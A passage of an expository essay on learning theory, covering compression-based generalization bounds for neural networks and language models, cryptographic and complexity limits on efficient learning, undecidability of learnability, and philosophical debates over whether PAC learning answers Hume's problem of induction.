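A rule that fits 50,000 random labels from ten categories almost always needs at least about 166,000 bits to describe, because anyone with the images and the rule can recover the labels. The bound then allows a gap of more than 100 percentage points between training error and true error, so it is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. If a network trained on true labels could be described in 10,000 bits, the same bound would limit the gap to about 26 percentage points.

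Short descriptions of real networks are hard to find. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces the first success to Dziugaite and Roy in 2017. A compression method from 2022 gave an error bound of 40.9 per cent for a network that classifies ImageNet pictures, where guessing would be wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The 2025 paper criticises most of these bounds for applying to a compressed or randomised version of the network rather than the one people use.

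Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a bound for language models. Their loss on a token, measured in *nats*, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11 nats, and a typical model's training loss is about 2. For a model trained on 20 tokens per weight and stored at 3 bits per weight, they estimate the following contributions to the gap.

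| Source of the gap | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Length of the model's description | 1.2 |
| Mixing in some uniform guessing, to limit the worst possible loss | 0.5 |
| Rounding the weights to 3 bits | 0.1 |
| Variation in the loss | 0.03 |

The total is about 1.8 nats, so the bound on the loss is about 3.8 nats. The model gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 14 per cent on its training text, and the bound guarantees at least about 2 per cent on new tokens. A uniform guess would give 0.002 per cent. Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia family of open models and found that it was better for larger models.

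This guarantee is narrower than a PAC guarantee, however. Successive tokens in a text are not independent, so the theorem keeps the training contexts fixed and bounds the model's prediction error on newly drawn next tokens for those contexts. It does not directly cover new documents.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found much shorter descriptions by encoding the training process instead of the weights:

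1. A teacher model trains on real text.
2. A student model generates possible training samples for itself, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce.
3. The teacher selects one of the samples in such a way that the selected samples follow the teacher's own distribution. The code records only which sample it was, which takes few bits when the two models nearly agree.
4. The student trains on that sample, and the process repeats. Anyone with the list of selections can rerun the student's training and obtain exactly the same model.

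For models trained at 20 tokens per weight, the code takes about 1 bit per weight, and this number falls as the models grow. At 1 bit per weight, the formula of Finzi and colleagues gives a gap of about 0.7 nats, down from 1.8. Qiu and colleagues obtained better bounds than an idealised method would give by storing each weight in 4 bits without loss of accuracy. They also found that larger models need fewer bits in total to reach the same loss. When a model was trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, as expected if the model was starting to memorise them.

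The guarantee applies to the student, which only approximates a model trained in the ordinary way. Producing the code could take impossibly long, so the researchers calculated its length without writing it out. This does not weaken the bound, which requires only that the code exist.

### Is a preference for simple functions an explanation?

The compression results fit a popular account of why large networks succeed. Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-wrote both language-model papers, argued in 2025 that a learner needs a flexible class together with a soft preference for simple rules. The class lets it fit almost anything, and the preference determines which of the many perfectly fitting rules it returns. Chris Mingard and colleagues similarly attribute networks' success to a bias towards functions that a short program can compute. Wilson and Pavel Izmailov had supported this kind of account in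 2020 by showing that the puzzle is not peculiar to neural networks. They reproduced the random-label results with Gaussian processes, a much older statistical method that explicitly favours smooth functions.

It is harder to establish which kind of simplicity matters. Zhang and colleagues showed that for linear models, the standard training method, started with all weights at zero, picks the perfectly fitting solution with the smallest *norm*, a measure of the weights' overall size. But a smaller norm did not mean a lower error. On a set of handwritten digits, preprocessing the images raised the norm from about 220 to 390 but cut the test error from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent.

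Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of good method. VC theory gives better guarantees for classes of low dimension, but they know of no comparable theorem that simpler individual rules generalise better. They also apply this objection to the PAC-Bayes bounds, which are tight only if the rules that fit the data happen to be short under the chosen prior.

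This does not invalidate the bounds, and Qiu and colleagues have measured how short the descriptions are. But the bounds do not explain why training on real text or images produces compressible models. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument infers from the training curve that a model contains little information, but does not explain why.

The mathematician Mikhail Belkin has called for a new theory of induction. When he and his colleagues enlarged several kinds of model, test error fell, rose until the model was just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then fell again, often below its earlier minimum. The classical account of overfitting predicts only the first fall and the rise.

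Sterkenburg thinks it too early to discard the older theory, because parts of it may survive in a new one. Work by Peter Bartlett and colleagues on linear regression suggests how this could happen. In the cases they analysed, a function that fits noisy data perfectly is the sum of a simple part, which makes the useful predictions, and a spiky part, which fits the noise in the labels and has almost no effect elsewhere. They argue that classical theory accounts for the accuracy of the simple part. It is still unknown whether trained language models can be divided in the same way.

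## Learning in polynomial time

The bounds so far cover the number of examples but not computing time, although Valiant's original definition required the learner to finish in polynomial time. With unlimited time, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any rule that a circuit of polynomial size can compute. But Servedio notes that the learner that achieves this takes exponential time, because it has to search an enormous class for a rule that fits the examples.

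Nobody has proved that such a search is necessary. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Checking whether a rule fits a sample is fast, so if P = NP, finding a rule that fits would be fast too, and so would learning. Any proof that fast learning is impossible therefore needs an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP, and whether P = NP was still an open question in early December 2026.

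### Restricting the form of the answer

Suppose a mushroom is edible if it meets every condition on at least one of three lists. Such a rule is a *3-term DNF formula*. With 20 features and ε = δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound is 1,379 examples, but finding three lists that fit them is hard.

In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988), Pitt and Valiant proved that no polynomial-time learner can always do this unless NP = RP. RP contains the problems for which a fast randomized algorithm returns "yes" at least half the time when that is correct, and never when it is wrong. Assuming NP ≠ RP is at least as strong as assuming P ≠ NP.

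Servedio sketches a version of the proof that uses graph colouring, the puzzle of giving each point in a network one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A fast algorithm for this puzzle would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

1. Give each point a feature of its own. For each point, create an edible mushroom that has every feature except that one. For each line, create a poisonous mushroom that lacks only the features of the two points it joins.
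2. If a colouring exists, three lists fit these mushrooms. The red list requires the features of all the points that are not red, and the other two work the same way. An edible mushroom that lacks only a red point's feature passes the red list. A poisonous mushroom could pass a list only if both of its missing features belonged to points of the same colour.
3. If three lists fit, they provide a colouring. Colour each point according to a list that its edible mushroom passes. Suppose two joined points got the same colour. Their two edible mushrooms pass the same list, so it cannot require either missing feature. It cannot require the absence of any feature either, since at least one of the two mushrooms has it. The list would then accept the poisonous mushroom for the line between them.
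4. Draw examples from these mushrooms with equal probability, and set ε below 1 divided by their number. Any rule with an error of at most ε then makes no mistakes. If a colouring exists, a fast learner would probably find it, and if none exists, checking the learner's answer would expose a mistake.

Servedio reports that even if the target needs only two lists, a fast learner allowed *k* lists, for any fixed *k*, cannot guarantee an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/*k*, again unless NP = RP.

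The difficulty disappears if the learner may answer in another form. The rule "(ring and no spots) or (not pungent)" is equivalent to "(ring or not pungent) and (no spots or not pungent)". In the same way, we can rewrite any 3-term DNF formula as a *3-CNF formula*, a list of conditions that must all hold, each an "or" of at most three features or their absences. With 20 features, there are 9,920 such conditions, leaving out those that are always true. The elimination algorithm works on these conditions too, and it runs in polynomial time.

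The forager needs more data to use this faster method. There are many more 3-CNF formulas, so the finite-class bound rises from 1,379 examples to about 137,600.

The colouring argument does not rule out this method, because some 3-CNF formula fits the artificial mushrooms whether or not a colouring exists. For each line, the formula requires at least one of the two points' features. Finding a formula that fits therefore does not show whether a colouring exists.

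A *proper* learner must return a rule from the class it is learning, while an *improper* learner may return any rule that is quick to evaluate. Every 3-term DNF formula has an equivalent 3-CNF formula, but the larger class of 3-CNF formulas is easier to learn properly.

### Small classes that no fast learner can learn

Cryptography provides classes that are hard to learn in any form. A *pseudorandom function family* has one function for each *seed*, a secret string of *n* random bits. Anyone who knows the seed can compute the function quickly. Without the seed, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the function from one whose values come from coin tosses, even if it can query the function at any input. Such families exist if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

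With 256-bit seeds, the family has at most 2²⁵⁶ members, so its VC dimension is at most 256. A learner with unlimited time needs at most 3,609 examples at ε = δ = 0.05.

But suppose a fast learner existed. We could give it examples of an unknown function and test its rule on fresh inputs. The rule would probably be right at least 95 per cent of the time if the function came from the family, but only about half the time if coin tosses had decided the values. This test would distinguish the two cases, which we assumed no fast algorithm can do.

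Valiant made this observation in 1984. It applies even if all inputs are equally likely and the learner can query an oracle. Aaronson concludes that, if the basic assumptions of cryptography hold, learning is sometimes impossible because it takes too much computation, not because there is too little data. On these functions, a fast learner does no better than it would if every label were a coin toss, as in Wolpert's theorem.

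### Learning to break a code

Pseudorandom functions show that some small circuits are hard to learn, but those circuits may be complicated. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), treated an eavesdropper as a learner and found much simpler classes that are also hard to learn.

In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore produce training data by encrypting messages of her choice. If she could learn the decryption rule from these examples, she would break the code.

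For example, in a tiny version of the RSA cryptosystem, the recipient publishes the numbers 33 and 3. To encrypt the message 5, the sender raises it to the third power and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 26. The recipient knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and uses these factors to compute a secret exponent, 7. Dividing 26⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 5, the original message. In real use, the number used in place of 33 is too long for an eavesdropper to factor by any publicly known method.

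The learner's task is to predict the last binary digit of a message from its encrypted form. Werner Alexi and colleagues had proved that any fast method of predicting this digit noticeably better than chance yields a fast method of recovering whole messages. So even a *weak* learner, whose error is only slightly below one half, would break RSA.

Raising a number to a large secret power seems to require a complicated circuit, so Kearns and Valiant include part of the computation in the instances. Each instance lists the encrypted number and its repeated squares, which in this example are 26, 16 and 25. The owner only has to multiply together the ones that make up the secret power, here all three, because 7 = 1 + 2 + 4. A Boolean formula of polynomial size can do this. The eavesdropper can calculate the squares too, so including them does not make the code easier to break.

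They constructed three such problems, each with its own assumption.

| What no fast randomized algorithm can do, by assumption | What the learner must predict |
|---|---|
| Recover messages encrypted with RSA | The last binary digit of the message |
| Recognise squares modulo *N*, noticeably better than by guessing, when a standard quick test is inconclusive | Whether a number is a square |
| Factor Blum integers, products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 | The last binary digit of a message encrypted by a form of squaring |

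Each of these assumptions implies that no fast learner, proper or improper, can even weakly learn Boolean formulas of polynomial size. The same holds for finite automata, which read an input one symbol at a time and have limited internal states, and for threshold circuits of a certain fixed depth, which resemble simple neural networks.

### Simple rules and noisy labels

Even simpler rules may be hard to learn if some labels are wrong. Suppose a mushroom is edible when it has an odd number of the features on an unknown list. With 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ of these *parity* rules, and 1,447 examples are enough if every label is correct. Each example gives a linear equation about which features are on the list, and a computer can solve the equations in a fraction of a second.

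If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, Angluin and Laird's bound rises to about 91,000 examples. That number is still manageable, but the fast method fails because combining equations also combines their errors. In a November 2025 survey, Servedio reports that the best known running time is exponential in *n*/log *n* for *n* features, and that it is commonly believed that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

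Similarly, half-spaces can be learned in polynomial time when one of them classifies every example correctly. But if the best one classifies only 99 per cent of the examples correctly, finding one that classifies 51 per cent correctly is hard in general, assuming P ≠ NP.

The evidence about DNF formulas with an unlimited number of lists is less direct. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, showed that learning them is hard if refuting random *K*-SAT formulas is hard. Such a formula is a long series of random conditions, each an "or" of *K* variables or their negations. With enough conditions, almost certainly no assignment of values meets them all. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz assume that, for large enough *K*, no fast algorithm can distinguish these formulas from ones that some assignment satisfies.

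Assumptions of this kind can turn out to be false. An earlier proof that DNF formulas are hard to learn relied on a stronger assumption, which Allen and colleagues soon refuted by finding an efficient algorithm. Servedio describes the later assumption as considerably weaker and more standard.

The hardness may also depend on how the examples are distributed. An algorithm by Jeffrey Jackson learns DNF formulas in polynomial time if all combinations of features are equally common and the learner can query an oracle. Pitt and Valiant caution that their proofs concern particular distributions and leave open whether learning is feasible on natural ones.

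### Which assumptions still stand

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the algorithms, and neither company will publish its methods, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). The public therefore does not know whether the weaknesses affect any of the three problems that Kearns and Valiant used.

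An attack might make the key lengths in use unsafe but leave their results intact, because its running time could still grow faster than any polynomial. A general polynomial-time factoring algorithm, however, would defeat all three assumptions, because anyone who knows the factors of *N* can decrypt RSA and recognise squares. Peter Shor found such an algorithm for quantum computers in 1994, so the assumptions concern only ordinary computers.

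Breaking these codes would not by itself provide a fast way to learn formulas or automata, because Kearns and Valiant showed how to turn a learner into a code-breaker, but not the reverse. But it would remove their evidence that such learning is hard and reopen the question. Some other hardness results would survive, such as Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov's result on learning intersections of many half-spaces, which is based on a problem about lattices instead of factoring. According to the joint statement, the US post-quantum standards are unaffected because they rely on different mathematics.

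The result about pseudorandom functions is harder to overturn, since it needs only *some* one-way function to exist. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes new attacks on the signature scheme HAWK and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Such attacks on individual systems do not show that one-way functions are impossible.

### Deciding whether a class is learnable

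If computing time is unlimited, a class of two-label rules is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Shai Ben-David, Pavel Hrubeš and colleagues proved in *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019) that, for a related task, the usual axioms of mathematics do not determine whether learning is possible.

In this task, an unknown distribution puts all its probability on finitely many numbers between 0 and 1. The learner sees a sample and must name a finite set of numbers with a total probability of at least 2/3. It has to succeed at least two times out of three. Naming only the numbers in the sample is not enough, because the distribution may cover far more numbers than the sample contains.

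The task would be easy with whole numbers, since the learner could name every number up to the largest in the sample. A similar method works for the numbers between 0 and 1 if the *continuum hypothesis* is true, meaning that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers.

1. Under this hypothesis, there is an unusual ordering of the numbers between 0 and 1 in which the predecessors of each number fit on a numbered list.
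2. The learner finds the sample number that comes last in this ordering. It names that number and goes down its list until it has covered the rest of the sample.
3. Two sample numbers determine the resulting set, and all the others fall inside it. That would be unlikely if the set had a low probability. By the union bound, 20 draws are enough.

Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues proved that the task is learnable if and only if there are only finitely many sizes of infinity between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. The standard axioms of mathematics do not determine whether this condition holds, so no quantity resembling the VC dimension can characterise learnability for all tasks of this type.

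The learner in this proof is a mathematical function that nobody could program, because the ordering exists only in the abstract. In 2020, Sushant Agarwal and colleagues therefore proposed *computable PAC learning*, which requires the learner to be a program. Under this definition, a finite VC dimension no longer guarantees that a class can be learned.

To see why, suppose every computer program has its own kind of mushroom. For each program that eventually halts, the class contains a rule that accepts that program's kind and one other kind, which encodes how many steps the program took. No two rules accept the same kind, so the VC dimension is 1. Now suppose a proper agnostic learner receives a sample in which every mushroom is edible and of one program's kind. If the program halts, the learner has to return the rule that accepts this kind. If it never halts, every rule in the class rejects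 the kind. The learner's answer would therefore show whether the program halts, which Alan Turing proved no program can determine in every case.

An improper learner avoids the problem by accepting the kind of mushroom it has seen. But Sterkenburg showed in 2022 that there are other classes of finite VC dimension that no program can learn, even improperly.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni argued that the VC theorem answers a version of the problem of induction, because it shows that generalising from a sample is reliable when the class has a finite VC dimension. Zhao proves that no algorithm can determine, for every class defined by a formula of arithmetic, whether its VC dimension is finite.

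The proof assigns a class to each computer program. Each input on which the program halts corresponds to one labelling, and 2ˡ inputs are enough to cover all the labellings of *l* instances. The class therefore shatters arbitrarily large sets if the program halts on infinitely many inputs, and has a finite VC dimension otherwise. Telling these cases apart is harder than the halting problem. Even a method that can revise its answer any finite number of times will fail to settle on the right one for some programs.

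Zhao concludes that the problem of induction returns as the problem of recognising when the theorem applies. There can be no universal test for this, but the forager can still choose a class whose dimension somebody has worked out, or one from a broad family known to have finite VC dimension. One such family contains all classes defined by formulas that use only real numbers, addition, multiplication and exponentiation, although adding the sine function removes the guarantee. Zhao accepts that such case-by-case answers often work. But mathematicians often cannot calculate the dimension even when it is finite, and the forager needs its value, or at least an upper limit, to know how many mushrooms to collect.

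## Whether PAC learning answers Hume

Zhao's result limits how often anyone can apply Harman and Kulkarni's argument about induction. It does not show whether the argument succeeds when someone knows a class's VC dimension. Harman and Kulkarni made this argument in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). Harman, Kulkarni and colleagues (2009) summarise and debate the book in *Special Issue III* of the journal *Abstracta*. The critics include the statistician Glenn Shafer and the philosophers Paul Thagard and Michael Strevens.

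### The argument in favour

Harman and Kulkarni begin by asking what could justify an inductive method. One popular answer in philosophy is *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their methods and beliefs to each other until the two no longer conflict. Harman and Kulkarni object that the results are often fragile and unreliable. They propose to judge a method instead by its reliability, meaning how likely its conclusions are to be correct. Learning theory provides a way to calculate this likelihood.

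In *Probably Approximately Correct* (2013), a book for general readers, Valiant bases induction on two assumptions. *Invariance* means that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. *Learnable regularity* means that the cases follow some pattern that a learner can find with feasible effort. If we ignore computing time, we can combine these ideas into one argument.

1. Invariance: the examples and the future cases are independent draws from one distribution.
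2. Regularity: some rule in a class of finite VC dimension, which the learner chose before seeing the data, has a low error.
3. If both assumptions hold and the sample is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the best-fitting rule in the class has an error at most ε above the lowest in the class.
4. Anyone who uses a method this reliable has good reason to trust its conclusions.
5. So people have good reason to trust some inductive conclusions.

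Step 3 is a theorem, so any dispute concerns the other premises. Invariance and regularity are factual claims, and step 4 is a philosophical claim about how a method's reliability relates to trust in a particular result.

### Invariance and the uniformity of nature

The i.i.d. assumption plays the same role as Hume's uniformity principle but differs in content. It holds even in a wood where a coin toss decides whether each mushroom is poisonous, so it does not require any pattern in the labels to continue, or even to exist. It also requires independence, which Hume's principle does not include. And it is precise enough to test on past data. By contrast, Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite arguments by Wesley Salmon and Elliott Sober that looking for a precise statement of the uniformity of nature is hopeless.

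Hume's argument still applies to the assumption that past and future samples come from the same distribution, however precise that assumption is. The distribution could change without contradiction, and inferring from past samples that the next one will come from the same distribution requires another induction.

Shafer doubts that the assumption is often true, and recalls an exchange of letters from 1703. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli wrote to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz that if the younger person outlived the older in 1,000 pairs, and the older outlived the younger in 500, he could safely conclude that the first outcome was twice as probable. Leibniz answered that new diseases attack mankind, and that no number of recorded deaths limits what may happen later. Shafer adds that tests generally show that the order of the examples matters in the data sets researchers use to compare learning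 methods, so researchers routinely shuffle the examples first. Shuffling makes the training and test examples alike, but researchers cannot shuffle future cases in with past ones.

A learner's own actions can also break the assumption. Sterkenburg reports an objection by the philosopher Kevin Kelly that beliefs guide actions, and actions can change the distribution that the beliefs were learned from. If a forager learns which mushrooms are edible and picks them all, a larger share of the remaining mushrooms will be poisonous.

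Harman and Kulkarni reply that the assumption is reasonable for some real tasks, such as reading handwritten postcodes. They add that slow change does little harm, and that extensions of the theory cover some processes whose probabilities evolve. Shafer also mentions that a weaker assumption can be enough for good predictions. The mix of cases may change, provided that the relation between features and labels stays fairly stable. These replies make the theory more widely applicable, but each still depends on an assumption about unobserved cases.

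Shafer describes a kind of forecasting that assumes no probability distribution. A forecaster gives a probability of rain each morning and learns each evening whether it rained. Shafer, Vovk and Takemura found that the forecaster can choose probabilities that pass statistical tests against the actual weather, however it turns out. They call this *defensive forecasting*. But passing a test does not make the forecasts informative. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent passes a test that compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain. Without an assumption about the weather, the guarantee covers only the forecaster's record, not tomorrow's weather.

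### Grue and the choice of class

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that someone who grants that nature is uniform still has to decide in which respect it is uniform. Goodman called an object *grue* if someone examines it before a certain time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Before *t*, every green emerald examined so far is also grue. The same evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which imply different colors for every emerald that nobody examines before *t*.

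The i.i.d. assumption excludes this version of the riddle without solving it, because it assumes that the distribution stays the same. If the date of examination is one of an emerald's features, emeralds examined after *t* come from a different distribution than the sample. If the date is not a feature, a switch from green to blue is itself a change in the distribution.

The problem remains in a version without dates. Call a mushroom *pungish* if it is pungent and does not have both spots and a ring, or if it is mild and does have both. The six mushrooms in the laboratory table are pungish exactly when they are pungent, but the two untested ones, which have both spots and a ring, are pungish exactly when they are mild. Suppose one forager describes mushrooms by spots, ring and pungency, and another by spots, ring and pungishness. Each considers only rules that depend on at most one feature.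 From the same six results, the first concludes that a pungent mushroom with spots and a ring is poisonous, and the second that it is edible.

The second forager's class seems contrived only because English has a word for "pungent" and none for "pungish". A speaker who had only "pungish" would need an equally clumsy phrase to define "pungent". Each class has eight rules and a VC dimension of 3, so the same guarantee applies to both. As Sterkenburg notes, the dimension of a class does not depend on the language used to state its rules. This makes it an objective measure of the class, but it also means the dimension gives no reason to prefer pungency to pungishness.

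PAC theory does limit the damage from a bad choice of words. Suppose the pungency rule is true and a forager is undecided between it and the pungishness rule. The two rules disagree only about mushrooms with both spots and a ring. At ε = δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound for eight rules is 102 examples. If these mushrooms make up more than 5 per cent of the wood, the chance that 102 draws miss them all is at most about 0.5 per cent, and a single one eliminates the wrong rule. If they are rarer, choosing the wrong rule gives an error of at most 5 per cent. So under invariance, a grue-like rule is dangerous only if the learner's class leaves out the better alternatives.

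The forager cannot include every alternative, because if we allowed every possible redefinition of "pungent", the class would contain all 256 rules and the no-free-lunch theorems would apply. The theory does not explain how to select the rules, and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom Sterkenburg quotes, objects that the guarantees help only if one of the rules we selected beforehand agrees with the data "by good fortune".

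However, the learner needs the regularity assumption only to promise success in advance. Suppose the forager has settled on a rule, and it mislabels 20 of 1,000 fresh examples. Hoeffding's inequality then limits its true error to about 6 per cent, with at most a 5 per cent chance that the fresh sample is misleading. This holds however the forager arrived at the rule, so nobody has to justify the class. The calculation still requires invariance, which is therefore the harder of the two assumptions to do without.

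### Reliable methods and particular conclusions

Even if both assumptions hold, step 4 has a problem, because δ is not the probability that the learner's rule is bad. Sterkenburg warns that the guarantee strictly implies nothing about that rule except that a reliable method selected it.

The earlier strict and lenient rules for edible mushrooms, which disagree only about mild, spotted ones, show why this matters. Suppose that one of the two rules is right, and that just over 5 per cent of the mushrooms in a wood are mild and spotted. A sample of 59 will include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time, and the forager can check whether it does. If it does, the label on that mushroom shows for certain which rule is right. If it doesn't, the sample gives no evidence either way. The 95 per cent figure is correct for the method, but it is not a sensible degree of confidence in either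 situation.

Strevens makes the same point with a traveller about to board an aircraft, who wants to hear that there is good reason to believe the theory of aerodynamics behind its design. On Strevens's reading, learning theory justifies only methods, not the beliefs they produce. The theorist can therefore tell the traveller only that the method behind the design will eventually lead to the truth.

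This description fits theories of eventual success better than it fits PAC learning, which fixes a sample size and an error rate. Harman and Kulkarni point out the difference, and reply that the training data and the features of a new case are together evidence for the label the method gives that case. This reply restates step 4 of the argument without defending it. *Reliabilists*, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, will find the step easy to accept. Others regard the method's success rate as one piece of evidence, which a learner should set aside if the sample turns out to be unusual.

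Thagard objects that reliability is not the only goal of induction. Someone could confirm that everything in a room weighs less than 100 kilograms, and the conclusion would be reliable but pointless. Scientists also want to understand why things happen, so they infer the existence of things they cannot directly observe. Such inferences have led to mistakes like phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released, but also to electrons and viruses. Strevens similarly imagines a science that might predict well without explaining anything. It has no laws and predicts each new case from the most similar old ones in a growing data bank.

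Harman and Kulkarni answer that a learner could choose a class of rules that provide understanding, and that labels can stand for unobservable properties such as mental states. They concede that learning theory is not a complete account of induction, and say they aimed to show what we can establish about induction *a priori*. This makes their position easier to defend, but they no longer claim to cover much of the reasoning that people most want justified, such as the case for Newton's physics.

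### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that learning theory cannot justify its own assumptions, and ask what kind of justification it can still provide. They first distinguish two ways of thinking about a learning algorithm. A *data-only* algorithm takes a sample and returns a rule, while a *model-dependent* algorithm also needs a model, such as a hypothesis class. "Pick the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes" is model-dependent, because nobody can follow the instruction without a class.

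The no-free-lunch theorems apply to data-only algorithms, which take nothing but data as input. Picking the best-fitting rule from a hypothesis class becomes such an algorithm once we fix the class, and it then fails in some situations where the same method would succeed with another class. The general method also takes the class as an input, so it only makes sense to ask how well it does relative to each class. Learning theory answers that question.

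For a finite class *H* and a sample of size *m*, the expected error of the best-fitting rule is at most √(ln |*H*| / (2*m*)) above the lowest in the class, whatever the distribution. For the 22 rules that depend on at most one of ten features, and a sample of 1,000, this bound is 3.9 percentage points. By the same calculation, picking the worst-fitting rule gives an expected error within 3.9 points of the highest in the class. This class contains the opposite of each of its rules, so if its best rule has an error of 10 per cent, its worst has an error of 90 per cent. Picking the best-fitting rule then gives an expected error of at most 14 per cent, and picking the worst-fitting rule gives at least 86 per cent.

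The same reasoning answers Wolpert's claim that cross-validation is no better justified than anti-cross-validation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald analyse a simple version of cross-validation that holds back half the data. With 100 candidate methods and 10,000 examples, the selected method's expected error is at most 2.1 percentage points above that of the best candidate. The expected error under anti-cross-validation is correspondingly close to that of the worst candidate.

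This view of algorithms matches a view of induction that several philosophers have defended. Sober argues that Hume made a logical error, because the fact that every induction requires some assumption does not imply that there is one assumption every induction requires, just as everyone's having a mother does not imply that one woman is everyone's mother. If there is no single uniformity principle, a defence of one induction need not be circular. For example, a forager might defend a class of rules about smell by citing facts about the chemistry of poisons, which chemists support with other inductions that have their own assumptions.

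This replaces Hume's circle with a regress that may have no end. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling, because no step in it depends on an enormous, untestable assumption about the whole world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this settles the matter, but they find the local view closer to actual inquiry, in which people question particular assumptions rather than the uniformity of nature. They add that the regress soon leads outside machine learning, because people did not get their background knowledge by running learning algorithms. They conclude that the full justification of a machine's conclusions "reduces to the original problem of induction".

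One objection is that picking the best-fitting rule from any class already assumes that the data are not misleading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, and call this a bias towards uniformity. The bias provably helps if the sample is i.i.d., so the justification is relative to the i.i.d. assumption as well as to the class. They also acknowledge that their distinction between method and model is harder to apply to deep neural networks.

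### A reason to prefer simpler classes

Sterkenburg uses relative justification to defend a preference for simple classes. The argument concerns means and ends.

1. A learner wants a method with a PAC guarantee relative to the learner's prior knowledge.
2. To get one, the learner has to express that knowledge as a class of finite VC dimension. A lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee from the same sample.
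3. So the learner has a reason to express the knowledge in as simple a class as it allows.

The words "as it allows" are necessary. Without them, the best choice would always be a class with only one rule, which has dimension 0. The learner would be certain to find the best rule in that class, but the rule might have a high error, since the guarantee limits only the excess error.

Suppose the forager has 1,000 examples with 20 features each. The formula for finite classes limits the expected excess to 4.3 percentage points for the 42 rules that depend on at most one feature, and to 10.5 points for the conjunctions. The conjunctions give a better overall bound only if the best of them is more than 6 points more accurate than the best of the 42 rules. Whether that is likely depends on what the forager knows about mushrooms.

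Often the learner knows too little to justify any class small enough for a useful bound. Structural risk minimization helps, but the learner still has to choose the sequence of classes beforehand. The argument describes careful learners who turn knowledge into a class, but Sterkenburg admits that engineers often choose network designs by trial and error, without fully understanding the assumptions they are building in.

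Sterkenburg places the argument in a tradition, including Charles Sanders Peirce, Isaac Levi and Bas van Fraassen, that rejects the demand to justify all our beliefs from nothing. In this tradition, inquiry always begins with beliefs that nobody currently doubts, and the interesting question is how to improve them. The argument for simpler classes has force only for someone who starts this way, rather than by doubting everything at once.

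### Learning in the limit

The ornithologist's method for ravens comes from the tradition of learning in the limit, which Putnam and E. Mark Gold founded in the 1960s and Kelly later developed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same approach to grue.

Suppose we know that either all emeralds are green, or they are all grue for some unknown time *t*. One method is to conjecture that all emeralds are green and, if a blue one turns up, switch to the grue hypothesis with the *t* it reveals. This method settles on the truth in every case. Another method is to always conjecture that the emeralds are about to turn blue, which never reaches the truth if all emeralds are green.

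This argument does not rely on grue being unnatural, and it gives the same result for people who speak in terms of grue. But it depends on the list of possibilities, and for some other lists a similar analysis favours grue. More generally, a method can identify the true hypothesis in the limit exactly when each hypothesis is a finite or countable union of refutable ones. A hypothesis is *refutable* if, whenever it is false, some finite set of observations would show that it is false. "All but finitely many swans are white" is not refutable, because it is consistent with any finite number of black swans. But it is the union of "at most one swan is black", "at most two swans are black" and so on, each of which is refutable.

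Salmon objected that a method can behave in any way in the short run and still succeed eventually. It could predict blue for the first million emeralds, then switch to the sensible strategy and reach the truth. One response is to require as few changes of mind as possible. The sensible method changes its mind at most once. A method that starts with a grue hypothesis may have to change to "green" after more green emeralds are observed, and again when a blue one appears. While only green emeralds have been observed, a method that guarantees the fewest changes must either conjecture that all emeralds are green or withhold judgement.

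This offers advice for the short run without requiring a distribution or independent examples. It gives a reason to adopt a conjecture but no evidence that the next emerald will be green.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's weighted average of all computable predictors is another attempt to avoid choosing a restricted class. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) suggest in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that it can be seen as solving the problem of formalising optimal induction. They present it as combining Occam's razor with Epicurus's advice to keep every theory consistent with the observations.

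In a basic version, the hypotheses are all the programs that print sequences of 0s and 1s, written in a code where no program is the beginning of another. A program of *b* bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᵇ, and the code ensures that the weights add up to at most 1. The method discards any program whose output contradicts the data. It then assigns the next symbol a probability of being 1 equal to the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print 1 next.

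A short argument shows how powerful this is. Suppose a program of *b* bits generates the actual sequence.

1. The method never discards that program, so the remaining weight never falls below 2⁻ᵇ.
2. Whenever the method gives the symbol that actually comes next a probability of 1/2 or less, at least half of the remaining weight disappears.
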